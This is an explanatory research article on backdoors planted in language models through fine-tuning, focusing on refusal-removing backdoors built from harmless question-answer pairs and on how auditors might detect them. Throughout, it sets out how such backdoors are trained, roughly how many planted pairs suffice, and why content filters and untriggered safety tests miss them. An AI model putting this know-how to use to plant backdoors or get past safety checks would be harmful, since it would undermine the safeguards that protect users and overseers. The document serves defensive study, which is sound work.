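# Detecting backdoors planted in language models with harmless question-answer pairs

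## What the backdoor is and who can check for it

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour learned in training that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a style of writing or a topic. Without it, the model behaves as users expect, so ordinary use does not reveal the backdoor. Attackers can plant a backdoor that removes refusals, so that a model that normally declines to help with a crime will help when the request contains the trigger. They can do this with training examples that contain nothing harmful, so a defence that only looks for harmful content can miss them.

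In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace backdoor attacks to BadNets, a 2017 attack on image classifiers. The attacker adds a small patch to some of the training images and changes their labels to a chosen class. The classifier learns to associate the patch with that class, and then assigns the class to any image with the patch.

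Triggers also differ in who sets them off. *ConfGuard* (2025) distinguishes triggers that the attacker types from common words that ordinary users will eventually type without knowing their effect. A backdoor that removes refusals mostly serves the attacker, who wants the harmful answer, but other people will also set it off if the trigger is a common enough word.

### Fine-tuning, refusals and adapters

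A developer first trains a language model on a very large body of text, then fine-tunes it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The base model is the model as it was before the fine-tuning under suspicion. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples are question-answer pairs. Each pair consists of a user's message, which can be any request, and the reply the model should learn to give. The sets can be small. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, gives a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50 good ones.

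Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so as to make each answer more probable after its question. In symbols, it minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for a question, $y$ for its answer, and the sum runs over all the pairs. Nothing in the formula refers to harm or to anybody's intentions. A pair that an attacker wrote counts like any other, and where a trigger regularly accompanies a certain kind of answer, learning that connection makes the sum smaller.

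Changing every weight of a large model is expensive, and many people use low-rank adapters (LoRA) instead. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, give the arithmetic. The original weight matrix $W$, of size $d \times k$, stays frozen, and training changes only two thin matrices, $A$ of size $d \times r$ and $B$ of size $r \times k$, whose product it adds to the original:

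$$W' = W + AB$$

The rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. With $d = k = 4096$ and $r = 8$, the full matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while the two thin ones together have 65,536, or 0.4% as many, which is still more than enough for a backdoor. An adapter often comes as a separate file, and an auditor who has that file has exactly what the fine-tuning changed.

A refusal is a reply in which the model declines a request, usually with a short explanation. Before developers let customers fine-tune a model, they train it to refuse requests for help with things like violence, fraud and weapons. A customer who plants a backdoor through fine-tuning therefore has to remove these refusals in one situation and keep them in all others.

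### Where a guardrail can stand

A guardrail model is a separate classifier that marks text as safe or unsafe. Microsoft, for instance, runs classifiers that sort text into four categories of harm (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and four levels of severity, from safe to high. The guardrail activates when a text's severity exceeds the threshold for its category.

An operator can use such a classifier in three places: on the question-answer pairs before training, on users' requests before they reach the model, and on the model's answers before they reach the user. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a check before training for the company's cloud customers. If the uploaded data contain harmful content above a set severity, the training job fails and the customer receives a list of the categories of harmful content found. Microsoft's filter also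 checks both requests and answers.

Screening of this kind is usually pointwise. A pointwise filter judges each example or conversation alone, without comparing it with others.

Both companies also question the finished model before releasing it to the customer. OpenAI assesses its behaviour in 13 categories and blocks deployment if too many answers in any category fail. This tests the model itself, so it is not a guardrail in the sense above, though a classifier may well grade the answers. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning platform. New customers can no longer join, and self-serve creation of fine-tuning jobs becomes restricted on January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned stay available until OpenAI retires their base models, so they will still need checking after that date.

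### Three kinds of backdoor, and an older namesake

Which checks could detect the backdoor depends on what the attacker puts into the training pairs. In the examples below, [trigger] stands for any word or phrase.

- A **harmful-data backdoor** uses answers that are themselves harmful. Question: "[trigger] How do I break into a house?" Answer: usable instructions for burglary.
- A **benign-label backdoor** uses harmless answers, though some of the questions are harmful. Question: "[trigger] How do I break into a house?" Answer: a polite reply with no information about burglary in it.
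- A **benign-pair backdoor** uses pairs in which both question and answer are harmless. Question: "[trigger] How do I repot a fern?" Answer: sound advice on repotting ferns.

A guardrail that screens the data can catch the burglary pair with instructions through either the question or the answer, since both are harmful. If the answer is the polite reply, only the question can give the pair away. The fern pair contains nothing to flag, because people do ask about ferns and the advice is correct. It is part of an attack only because of how it relates to the other pairs, and a pointwise filter misses this because it checks each pair separately.

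Surprisingly, the fern pair can do damage. Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Wolf Hidden in Sheep's Conversations* that harmless pairs were enough to make a model stop refusing when a trigger is present. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) studies the benign-label variety by pairing unsafe questions with a cooperative but empty reply.

In the literature on classifiers, the similar term "clean-label" means something else. In a clean-label backdoor attack, as Vassilev and colleagues define it, the attacker cannot change the labels of the examples he tampers with. Suppose he puts a small sticker on correctly labelled photographs of dogs. The classifier may come to treat the sticker as a sign of dogs, and then label a cat with a sticker as a dog. The attack typically needs more tampered examples than one with false labels, but it is more realistic because the attacker doesn't need control over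 the labels. It makes the classifier choose the wrong label from a fixed list, whereas a benign-pair backdoor leads a language model to write long answers to questions that resemble nothing in the planted data. If a paper reports success against "clean-label" attacks, a reader has to find out which kind it tested, since detecting the classifier attack doesn't show that a method can detect benign-pair backdoors.

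The same caution applies among language models. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) released a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models, with triggers that range from single words to styles of phrasing and named people. For the models whose backdoor stops them from refusing, the planted answers came from a collection of harmful replies. A detector's score on those models is therefore direct evidence about backdoors planted with harmful data, but little more than a reason to try the detector on backdoors planted with harmless question-answer pairs.

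### Four auditors

A fine-tuning service is in the strongest position to check for a backdoor because it receives the customer's data, does the training, and has both the base model and the result. It can also train a clean control, a model fine-tuned in the same way but without the backdoor, to see what ordinary fine-tuning changes. Hughes and colleagues could build exact controls for their benchmark because they knew which examples they had poisoned and could leave them out. A service doesn't know which examples are poisoned, so it has to train its control on other data for a similar task.

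A buyer of data has only a file. The finished model does not exist yet, so the buyer cannot question it or inspect its weights. But the buyer can fine-tune a small model on the file and examine that, which takes some computing time and brings the buyer much closer to the service's position.

Someone who downloads a model has its weights, but almost never the data used to train it. Hughes and colleagues treat this as the realistic case. Their defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data, no trusted reference model, no knowledge of the trigger, and no assurance that there is a backdoor to find. They object that earlier defences rely on having one or more of these. The objection is weaker for a fine-tuned model whose uploader names the base model, because the downloader can get that base from its original publisher and compare the two. It still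 applies fully if the uploader named the wrong base, or if the base already had the backdoor, since comparing two models that share a backdoor won't reveal it.

A user of an API, an interface through which programs send requests to a model on somebody else's computers, has only the answers. Vassilev and colleagues call this query access. It rules out a good deal. A scanner that Microsoft built to search models for triggers, for example, needs the model files and does not work through an API. (The company's announcement mentions no benign-pair backdoors among its tests.)

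| Auditor | Holds | Tests open to them | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning service | Training data, fine-tuned weights, base model | Filtering single examples; comparing examples across the dataset; searching the weights for a trigger; comparing the model with its base or a clean control; monitoring, if it also hosts the model | Nothing in principle |
| Buyer of data | Training data | Filtering single examples; comparing examples across the dataset; fine-tuning a trial model and testing that | Any test of the model that will finally go into service |
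| Downloader of a model | Fine-tuned weights, often the base model | Searching the weights for a trigger; comparing the model with its base; monitoring requests and answers once the model is in use | Any test of the training data |
| User of an API | Answers | Sending test requests; filtering their own requests and the answers; testing single requests for signs of a trigger | Anything that needs weights or data |

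The rows can change. A downloader may persuade the uploader to share the dataset, and a service that deletes a customer's data after training loses half of its advantage. Microsoft's fine-tuning service stores only whether its safety evaluation found the model deployable, so anyone who later wanted to know what the evaluation found would have to rerun the tests.

### Four results a test can give

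"We detected the backdoor" can mean four different things, and they do not support the same conclusions.

A test of a dataset finds suspicious examples, which the auditor can read and remove before training. But these examples are evidence only about the data. The auditor can find out whether a model trained on them would learn a backdoor only by testing such a model.

Other tests flag a model as suspicious because its weights or behaviour differ from those of clean models, but they do not identify the trigger. This may be enough for someone choosing between two downloads, since they can take the other one. It is of little use to someone who has to prove that the model is backdoored or repair it.

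A recovered trigger is worth more, because anybody who can send the model a request can check it. The auditor adds the string to a set of harmful requests and counts how many the model now answers. However, language models also have natural weak spots, so a search can turn up a decoy, a string that makes the model drop its refusals although nobody planted it. In the ToxScreen tests, searches that used gradients to optimise a string returned generic decoys and never the planted trigger.

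Finally, a check can flag a suspicious request to a model already in service. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) joins each user's request to a test request that the model refuses when it is sent alone, then looks for a change in the reply. The method needs neither data nor weights, but it can find a trigger only when somebody uses it, so a month without alarms may mean only that the attacker hasn't used the trigger yet.

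The defences that Vassilev and colleagues review include data sanitisation, model inspection and trigger reconstruction, which correspond to the results about examples, models and triggers. They add that most of these methods were designed for image classifiers and fixed trigger patterns. The categories therefore apply to language models better than the tools do.

### Two rates

The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers, and it needs to be reported both with and without the trigger. Suppose an auditor sends a model 200 harmful requests and it answers 6 of them (3%). When the auditor adds the suspected trigger to the same requests, the model answers 160 (80%). This 77-point gap indicates a backdoor, provided that adding the same string to the requests doesn't produce a similar gap in the base model. Suppose another model answers 150 of the requests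 (75%) without the string and 158 (79%) with it. Its rate with the trigger is almost the same as the first model's, but its high rate without the trigger shows that it has lost its refusals in general, which is dangerous but isn't a backdoor.

Successful attacks on a classifier are easy to count because the output either matches the attacker's label or doesn't. Free text requires a judgment about whether the reply actually helps with the harmful request. Hughes and colleagues use a classifier to make that judgment and also check for typical refusal phrases. Studies that use different judges can report different success rates for the same model, so small differences between papers deserve little weight.

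The false positive rate is the share of clean examples, models or requests that a detector wrongly flags. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 clean pairs and 50 planted ones, and a detector flags 45 of the planted pairs and 100 of the clean ones. It has found 90% of the planted pairs at a false positive rate of 1%, but fewer than a third of the 145 flagged pairs are planted. If the planted pairs are harmless to read, an auditor cannot identify them by reading. In live traffic, a detector with the same 1% rate would flag 10,000 out of a million clean requests a day, whether or not the model has a backdoor.

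## Why harmless pairs can weaken refusals

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the request and everything written so far. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer $y$ of $n$ tokens to a request $x$ is therefore a product:

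$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

Here $y_{<k}$ stands for the tokens before the $k$-th. The model cannot change a token after generating it, so an early choice affects all the later ones. An answer that starts with "I cannot" will probably go on to explain why, because most text that starts this way does.

Whether a model refuses depends heavily on the first few words of its reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) sent 330 harmful requests to two chat models. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with one of two stock phrases, and a Gemma model of similar size began 96.7% with a single phrase. They also tested the pretrained versions of both models, which had not been trained to refuse. The pretrained Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but when they started its reply with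 the first few words of a refusal, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Gemma's rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. The pretrained models could already complete a refusal, but usually did not start one on their own.

Safety training seems to supply that habit and not much else. Qi and colleagues fed the same harmful answers, token by token, to the chat model and the pretrained model and compared their predictions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

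$$D_k = \sum_{v} P_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{P_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{P_{\text{pre}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. They call this shallow safety alignment. Part of the cause is the training data: people who write model refusals don't write ones that start with harmful instructions and then break off, so the model gets no practice in breaking off.

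### Two factors

Let $t$ be the trigger, $o$ a cooperative opening (a few words that agree to help) and $h$ a harmful continuation. If nearly every harmful answer starts cooperatively, then

$$P(\text{harmful answer} \mid x, t) \approx P(o \mid x, t) \times P(h \mid x, t, o)$$

Qi and colleagues also write the probability of a harmful answer as the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. In an extreme case, safety training might push the first probability to 0 and leave the second at 1. The model would look perfectly safe, but anything that made it produce the first token would also make it produce the rest of the answer.

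As a hypothetical example, suppose a model opens cooperatively on 2% of harmful requests and continues harmfully in 60% of those cases. Its rate of harmful answers is 0.02 × 0.60 = 1.2%. Fine-tuning then plants a backdoor that raises the rate of cooperative openings to 95% when the trigger is present and changes nothing else. The rate of harmful answers becomes 0.95 × 0.60 = 57% with the trigger and stays at 1.2% without it.

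Harmless pairs can raise the first factor because an agreement to help is worded the same way whatever the question. If every planted answer that follows the trigger opens with such an agreement, training makes that opening more probable after the trigger. The data doesn't limit this effect to harmless questions, such as those about ferns, but only an experiment can show whether it spreads to questions about burglary.

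The best evidence that the first tokens matter in this way comes from an experiment by Qi and colleagues. They changed the fine-tuning procedure so that the model's predictions for the first five tokens of an answer had to stay close to their original values, while predictions for later tokens could change fairly freely. When they planted a backdoor using this procedure, the attack success rate with the trigger was 10.9% on Llama-2, compared with 90.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. On Gemma it was 1.9%, compared with 82.3%. These backdoors were planted with harmful data, so the result applies to benign-pair backdoors only by analogy.

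The same experiments included fine-tuning on harmless data with no trigger. After training on summaries of chat conversations, Llama-2 answered 23.4% of harmful requests, up from 1.5%. With the restriction on the first tokens, it answered only 3.2%. Gemma hardly changed. Harmless data can therefore weaken refusals in general, even when nobody intends it.

### Where the continuation comes from

The second factor is already present in the model before the attack. The pretrained Llama-2 that answered 68.6% of harmful requests had learned the subject matter from ordinary text, and had also learned that help follows an agreement to help. Safety training made the model unlikely to begin answering a harmful request, but mostly didn't change how it would continue once it had begun. The planted pairs therefore don't need to contain anything harmful.

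Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, use a property of the pretrained model to explain why training mainly changes the opening of an answer. Once an answer has started in one direction, the model expects it to continue that way. Training corrects a prediction in proportion to its error. If the model gives the next token of the training example a probability $p$, the correction to that token's score is $1 - p$. An opening token with $p = 0.05$ gets a correction of 0.95, and a later one with $p = 0.99$ gets 0.01. They prove more generally that if every later token has a probability above $1 - \varepsilon$, the gradient of the model's predictions at those positions stays below $C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ at the start of training, where $C$ limits how fast the scores can change with the weights.

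Their measurements support this less strongly than a reader of the proof might expect. On 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, two pretrained Llama models assigned much higher probabilities to tokens after the first few in both kinds of answer. But those probabilities settled at around 0.5, as Lyu and colleagues acknowledge, and at 0.5 the correction is still half its maximum. The property they describe probably explains part of the concentration on early tokens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers a second cause, which doesn't depend on what the model has already learned: every later prediction depends on the early tokens, so the weights that govern the early tokens receive corrections from many positions at once.

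Later work has mostly accepted the shallow account. *ShallowDefend* (2026) takes it as established and builds a defence on it. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) adds measurements from another family of models. It compares how confidently a safety-trained model and its pretrained version predict each token in replies to harmful questions, and keeps the 50 tokens with the largest differences. This shows which words express the refusal, but not how far into the answer safety training has an effect.

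Language-switching backdoors also provide evidence that a trigger can use abilities the model already has. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models in which a trigger makes an English text continue in another language, and reviews earlier findings that the trigger uses the model's existing language components instead of a separate circuit. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), some of the attention heads (parts of the model that pass information between tokens) that respond to the trigger also help process ordinary French or German. However, the developers planted these backdoors during pretraining, and switching languages is a different behavior from refusing.

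### Models that continue and models that stop

*The 'Sure' Trap*, published in November 2025, comes close to measuring the two factors separately. The experimenters planted a benign-label backdoor (harmful questions, each answered with a bare agreement) in Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and in GPT-3.5. They then tested each model on harmful requests that the original model had refused, and measured how often the answer opened with the agreement and how often it continued with harmful content, as judged by GPT-4o.

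With about 50 planted pairs, both Llama models began their responses cooperatively almost every time the trigger was present, and went on to produce harmful content in 60–80% of cases. Without the trigger, the 1B model's attack success rate stayed below 15%. GPT-3.5 also began cooperatively almost every time, but then stopped, so its attack success rate was close to zero.

*The 'Sure' Trap* tentatively attributes the difference to stronger safety training in GPT-3.5. A more mundane explanation is that the planted answers ended after the agreement and GPT-3.5 learned to end there too. Sending it harmless questions with the trigger would help distinguish the two explanations. If it stops after agreeing to those as well, it is probably copying its training data. In either case, the result concerns one old model and is weak evidence of how current commercial models would behave.

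The threshold of about 50 pairs hardly depended on the size of the dataset, which ranged from 1,000 to 10,000 examples for the Llama models. Fifty pairs are 5% of the smallest set and 0.5% of the largest. An auditor would therefore be wrong to dismiss a suspicious group of examples just because it makes up only 0.5% of the data.

The runs most relevant to a benign-pair backdoor are those from which the experimenters removed every harmful question. The model still produced the opening almost every time once there were more than about 150 planted pairs. But the 1B Llama model now gave harmful answers to only about 20% of triggered requests, against 5% without the trigger, and GPT-3.5 stayed near zero. The opening was as frequent as before, but the success rate was a fraction of what it had been, so something was stopping the answers after they had begun.

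### Returning to refusal

Kong and colleagues met the same obstacle when they tested two versions of their benign-pair backdoor that tied the trigger only to a cooperative opening. The models often produced the opening and then went back to refusing. Across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, seven of the eight combinations of version and model succeeded on only 6–17% of triggered requests, as judged by GPT-4o, and the eighth succeeded on 58%. The full method, which ties the trigger to more of the answer, succeeded on 73–79% with the same four models.

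The same experiment also used a rule-based judge, and its results suggest that the backdoor could fail without the model returning to outright refusal. Rule-based judges usually count any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. For one version on GLM-4-9B, the rule-based judge reported a success rate of 81%, while GPT-4o reported 12.5%. Most of the replies the rule-based judge counted as successes presumably contained neither a recognisable refusal nor real help. An auditor who only searches for refusal phrases would greatly overstate what such a backdoor can do.

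The two-factor product hides all this inside its second factor. It is more informative to write out the chances of turning back:

$$P(\text{harmful answer} \mid x, t) \approx P(o \mid x, t) \times \prod_{k=1}^{m} (1 - r_k) \times q$$

where $r_k$ is the probability that the answer turns back to a refusal at the $k$-th token after the opening, if it has not done so already, and $q$ is the probability that an answer which survives all $m$ tokens is actually harmful. Take 0.95 for the opening, 20 tokens at risk and, for simplicity, $q = 1$. If $r_k$ is 10% at each token, the result is 0.95 × 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If it is 1%, the result is about 78%. These numbers are invented too, but they show how a backdoor that produces the opening nearly every time can still fail on most requests, and how much an attacker gains from a small change further along.

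Qi and colleagues had already measured something close to the second factor. They forced Llama-2-7B-Chat to begin with the first tokens of a harmful answer, which amounts to setting the first factor to 1. The model went on to give a harmful answer in 42% of cases with 5 tokens, 56% with 20, and 57% with 40. Doubling the opening from 20 to 40 tokens therefore made little difference, and more than two in five attempts still didn't produce a harmful answer. Training can also change the chance that the model turns back. After further training that included 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, the same forced openings succeeded in between 2.8% and 4.5% of cases.

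So the first tokens strongly influence the outcome but don't determine it. Lyu and colleagues found a failure in the opposite direction, in which a short harmful passage placed in the middle of a refusal could turn the rest of the answer harmful, even when the model had been refusing at some length. They conclude that the depth of safety training is only part of the problem, and that a model must be able to stop producing harmful content wherever in the answer it begins.

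A model that starts to comply and then refuses must have some information to act on. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the internal signals that distinguish harmful exchanges from harmless ones persist while the model writes and become stronger as the answer grows. They are clearest at the special tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn, when experimenters insert these tokens partway through an answer. If that also holds for a backdoored model, it may still represent a request as harmful while complying with it.

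### Whether the model still recognises the harm

A finding from July 2026 seems to contradict this. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) compared a backdoored model's activations (the numbers it computes at each layer for each token) on harmless requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests with the trigger. In the first layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the activations for harmful requests were much the same with and without the trigger. By layers 11 and 21, the activations for triggered requests had moved closer to those for harmless requests, and at layer 31 they were more similar to those than to the activations for untriggered harmful requests. Li and colleagues conclude that the trigger makes the model process a harmful request as if it were harmless, and they use this finding to choose which neurons to prune.

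Under this explanation, the model opens cooperatively because it has misclassified the request as harmless, so it answers as it would any ordinary question. Under the explanation based on the cooperative opening itself, the model still represents the request as harmful but starts helping anyway.

The similarity in activations does not by itself favour the first explanation. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked at two places in the input: the last token of the user's request, and the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. At each place they scored an activation $a$ by

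$$s = \cos(a, \mu_1) - \cos(a, \mu_2)$$

where $\mu_1$ is the average activation for harmful requests that the model refused, $\mu_2$ is the average for harmless requests that it answered, and the cosine measures how nearly two activations point the same way. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model went on to answer still scored mostly as harmful. At the end of the formatting they scored like harmless ones. The second place therefore mainly reflects whether the model will refuse. Two requests can look alike there simply because the model is about to answer both.

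Other results also suggest that a model can recognise a request as harmful without refusing it. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests with compliant answers. The models began to accept new harmful requests, while their harmfulness scores at the end of the request hardly changed. *HARC* (2026) finds that the activation-space directions for harmfulness and refusal diverge in certain layers, and reports the same structure in five model families. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) shows in 100 controlled comparisons with identical user requests that a trigger lowers the refusal signal at the final token, but this doesn't establish whether the model's representation of harm also changed.

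There is also reason to expect benign-pair backdoors to behave differently from those that Li and colleagues studied, which were all planted with harmful data. In that data, the trigger marked harmful requests that the model should answer, so the model could fit the data by treating triggered requests as harmless. When every question is harmless, with or without the trigger, the trigger predicts the form of the answer but carries no information about harm. This favours the opening account for benign-pair backdoors, though the argument rests only on what the data could teach the model.

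A further experiment could start the model's answer with the cooperative opening, both with and without the trigger in the request, and compare the rates of harmful answers. If the trigger works only by producing that opening, the two rates should be about equal. If the rate is, say, 12% without the trigger and 75% with it, the trigger must also affect what comes later. The model may no longer detect the harm, or training may have tied the trigger to more of the answer than its first words.

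To separate those two, the tester has to put the trigger before the request, so that the last token stays the same, and measure the harmfulness score at the end of the request. A large drop that does not appear in a clean control given the same string would support Li and colleagues' explanation, and an unchanged score would count against it. Asking the model whether the request could cause harm is less reliable, because a trigger that makes agreement more likely could produce a "yes" whatever the model represents internally. The tester would have to ask the question both ways, with "yes" meaning harmful in one version and harmless in the other.

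## Why content filters and ordinary safety tests pass it

A guardrail model reads one text and returns a risk score, usually a number between 0 and 1. Many guardrail models compute a score for each category of harm, such as violence or fraud, and use the highest. When an operator screens training data this way, the text is a question-answer pair $z$, and the filter removes the pair if

$$s(z) \ge \tau$$

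where $s(z)$ is the score and $\tau$ is a threshold that the operator chooses.

Recall is the share of harmful texts that the filter flags. Suppose an operator tests a guardrail model on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless texts. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags 800 of the harmful texts and 10 of the harmless ones, so its recall is 80% and its false positive rate is 1%. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful texts but also flags more harmless ones. At 0.05, the model flags 970 harmful texts and 80 harmless ones, so its recall rises to 97% and its false positive rate to 8%.

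High recall doesn't help against a benign-pair backdoor. Recall measures the share of harmful texts that a filter catches, and the planted pairs are harmless. A guardrail model with 100% recall and no false positives would correctly pass every one of them.

### One pair at a time

What gives the backdoor away is how often a trigger and a form of answer occur together. Take an invented file of 5,000 harmless pairs, in which a certain phrase appears in 100 questions and 600 answers share a certain form. If the phrase and the form have nothing to do with each other, about

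$$\frac{100 \times 600}{5000} = 12$$

pairs should contain both. If all 100 questions with the phrase have answers of that form, something connects the two. It may be innocent, since people who ask for a list get lists, but a model trained on the file will learn the connection either way.

A pointwise filter has no access to these counts, so a pair that contains both the phrase and the form gets the same score whether it is one of 12 in a clean file or one of 100 in a poisoned file. To reject the planted pairs, the filter would also have to reject equally harmless pairs from honest customers.

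Suppose somebody moves the phrase in the poisoned file from its 100 questions to 100 others picked at random. Only about 12 pairs now contain both the phrase and the form, so the two are no longer connected and a model trained on the file has no backdoor to learn. But each pair is as harmless as before, and the guardrail model will flag about as many of them as it did the first time, which shows that it wasn't detecting the backdoor.

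Lowering the filter's threshold doesn't help if planted pairs have the same distribution of harm scores as ordinary ones, because the filter then removes both at the same rate at any threshold. A threshold that flags 5% of harmless pairs would remove about 5 of the 100 planted pairs and 245 of the other 4,900. The roughly 95 planted pairs left would still connect the phrase with the form.

The exception is a filter written by someone who already knows the phrase and the form. A rule that checks each pair on its own and flags any with both would catch all 100 planted pairs, and it would wrongly flag only about 12 in a clean file of the same size. So the argument applies to filters written without that knowledge, which an auditor who hasn't been tipped off can get only by comparing examples.

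People who read the data are in much the same position. Kong and colleagues report attack success rates near 100% with only 2% of the training pairs planted (presumably as measured by their more lenient rule-based judge, since GPT-4o's figures for the same attack are lower). If 2% of the pairs are planted, a reviewer who reads 50 at random will find one planted pair on average. The reviewer needs at least two to notice a resemblance, and the chance of finding that many is about 26%.

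### The DuoGuard test

Kong and colleagues tested this on their four open models by filtering each poisoned dataset with DuoGuard, a guardrail model, before fine-tuning. They used a strict threshold of 0.05. If the score is read as a probability, DuoGuard removed even pairs it rated 94% likely to be safe. For comparison, they planted five older backdoors using harmful answers. The table gives attack success rates with the trigger, as judged by GPT-4o, for three of the models.

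| Model | Harmful-data, unfiltered | Harmful-data, filtered | Benign-pair, unfiltered | Benign-pair, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (one typical harmful-data backdoor) | 72.5% | 0.8% | 79.2% | 86.7% |
| GLM-4-9B (range of five) | 65.0–72.5% | 3.3–7.5% | 77.5% | 69.2% |
| InternLM-3-8B (range of five) | 60.8–70.0% | 0.8–6.7% | 71.7% | 80.8% |

Filtering cut the success rate of the harmful-data backdoors to about the level of a clean fine-tune on all three models, with an average drop of 62.5 percentage points on Llama-3-8B. It had no consistent effect on the benign-pair backdoor.

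The apparent rise on Llama-3-8B doesn't mean that filtering strengthened the attack. Nearly all the percentages in these results are multiples of 1/120, which suggests a test set of 120 requests. If so, the number of successful attacks rose from 95 to 104, and retraining the model could easily produce a difference of nine. On GLM-4-9B, the number fell by ten.

These success rates show that enough planted pairs survived filtering to create the backdoor, but DuoGuard may still have removed some. The results also cover only one guardrail model. Another might score the same pairs somewhat differently, but the pointwise argument gives reason to expect a similar outcome, since it applies to any filter that scores harm.

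### Safety tests without the trigger

Unless the testers happen to use the trigger, a safety test of the finished model, such as OpenAI's, measures only the attack success rate without it.

Before filtering, Llama-3-8B with the benign-pair backdoor answered 11.67% of harmful requests without the trigger. A clean fine-tune of the same model answered 4.17%, and the models with harmful-data backdoors answered roughly 66% to 73%. A safety test with any sensible pass mark would reject the harmful-data models. Training on harmful answers had damaged their refusals in general, so most of them answered about as often without the trigger as with it and hardly had a backdoor in the strict sense.

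The benign-pair model is harder to fault. Its 11.67% is nearly three times the clean rate, but if the test had 120 requests, that is 14 answers compared with 5, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (about 7–19% and 2–9%). Ordinary fine-tuning can also do more damage, as the harmless chat summaries did to Llama-2 in tests by Qi and colleagues, so a service that rejected models at 12% would reject many honest customers.

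The backdoor was even harder to notice on the other models. GLM-4-9B answered 8.3% of untriggered requests with the benign-pair backdoor, against 5.0% for its clean fine-tune. InternLM-3-8B answered none, against 1.7%, so the backdoored model looked slightly safer than the clean one. Tests of general ability don't help either, since Kong and colleagues found no noticeable loss when they ran five standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning on all four models.

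Sending more requests without the trigger would make the estimate of the untriggered rate more precise but would reveal nothing about the triggered rate. With 12,000 requests, for example, a tester would know an untriggered rate of 11.67% to within about 0.6 percentage points.

A trigger that is a common phrase may turn up in the test by accident, but the average will probably hide it. Suppose the phrase occurs in 1% of the requests, and the model answers 80% of those and 5% of the rest. The overall rate is then

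$$0.99 \times 5\% + 0.01 \times 80\% = 5.75\%$$

which nobody would question. It costs little to keep the requests that the model answered and check whether they have any wording in common, and this may reveal what the average conceals.

### Adding refusals to the training data

Developers often mix refusals into fine-tuning data to protect a model's safety training. Kong and colleagues made 10% of the data harmful requests with proper refusals, but this did not remove the benign-pair backdoor. Without any filter, Llama-3-8B answered 81.7% of harmful requests with the trigger and none without it. The clean fine-tune under the same conditions answered 5.8%, so the backdoored model scored better on a safety test without the trigger.

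The refusals also lowered the untriggered rates of harmful-data backdoors on Llama-3-8B to between 0% and 5%, while their triggered rates stayed between 52% and 67%. A test without the trigger would therefore miss these backdoors too. The high untriggered rates in the earlier comparison came from training on harmful answers with no refusals to balance them, so an auditor shouldn't expect such rates from every harmful-data backdoor. A service that adds refusals to customers' data as a precaution may be removing the only sign of a backdoor that its own safety test could have detected.

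DuoGuard still stopped these harmful-data backdoors because their answers were as harmful as before. With both precautions in place, their triggered rates on Llama-3-8B were at most 2.5%, while the benign-pair backdoor's rate was still 67.5%. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the fourth model, the benign-pair backdoor's rate was 83.3% without the filter and 82.5% with it.

Placing example refusals in the prompt before the user's request had a similar effect. With unfiltered data, Llama-3-8B answered no untriggered requests and 83.3% of triggered ones. A tester who uses such a prompt in the safety test will see fewer unsafe answers, even though the model is just as dangerous.

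### The limit of pointwise defences

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has made the case against pointwise filters in more general terms. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, call an attack pointwise undetectable when every example in training and every exchange in use is, taken alone, an unsuspicious and naturally occurring conversation. They spell out two conditions:

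- The exchange is benign, which means that both the user and the model keep to the provider's usage policies.
- The exchange is unsuspicious, which means that the model would have been likely enough to write the answer before fine-tuning.

A filter that flagged such exchanges would also flag ordinary traffic, because the base model already produces answers like these for ordinary customers.

Davies and colleagues' argument that such attacks exist rests on two assumptions. The first is that providers allow some benign requests that contain harmful text, such as a request to translate a threatening letter. The second is that a model can answer the same kind of request in several equally natural ways, and that this variety persists from one question to the next. Both are realistic. OpenAI's published rules for its models permitted translation and classification of harmful text when Davies and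 colleagues wrote, and models that generate text by sampling vary their wording all the time.

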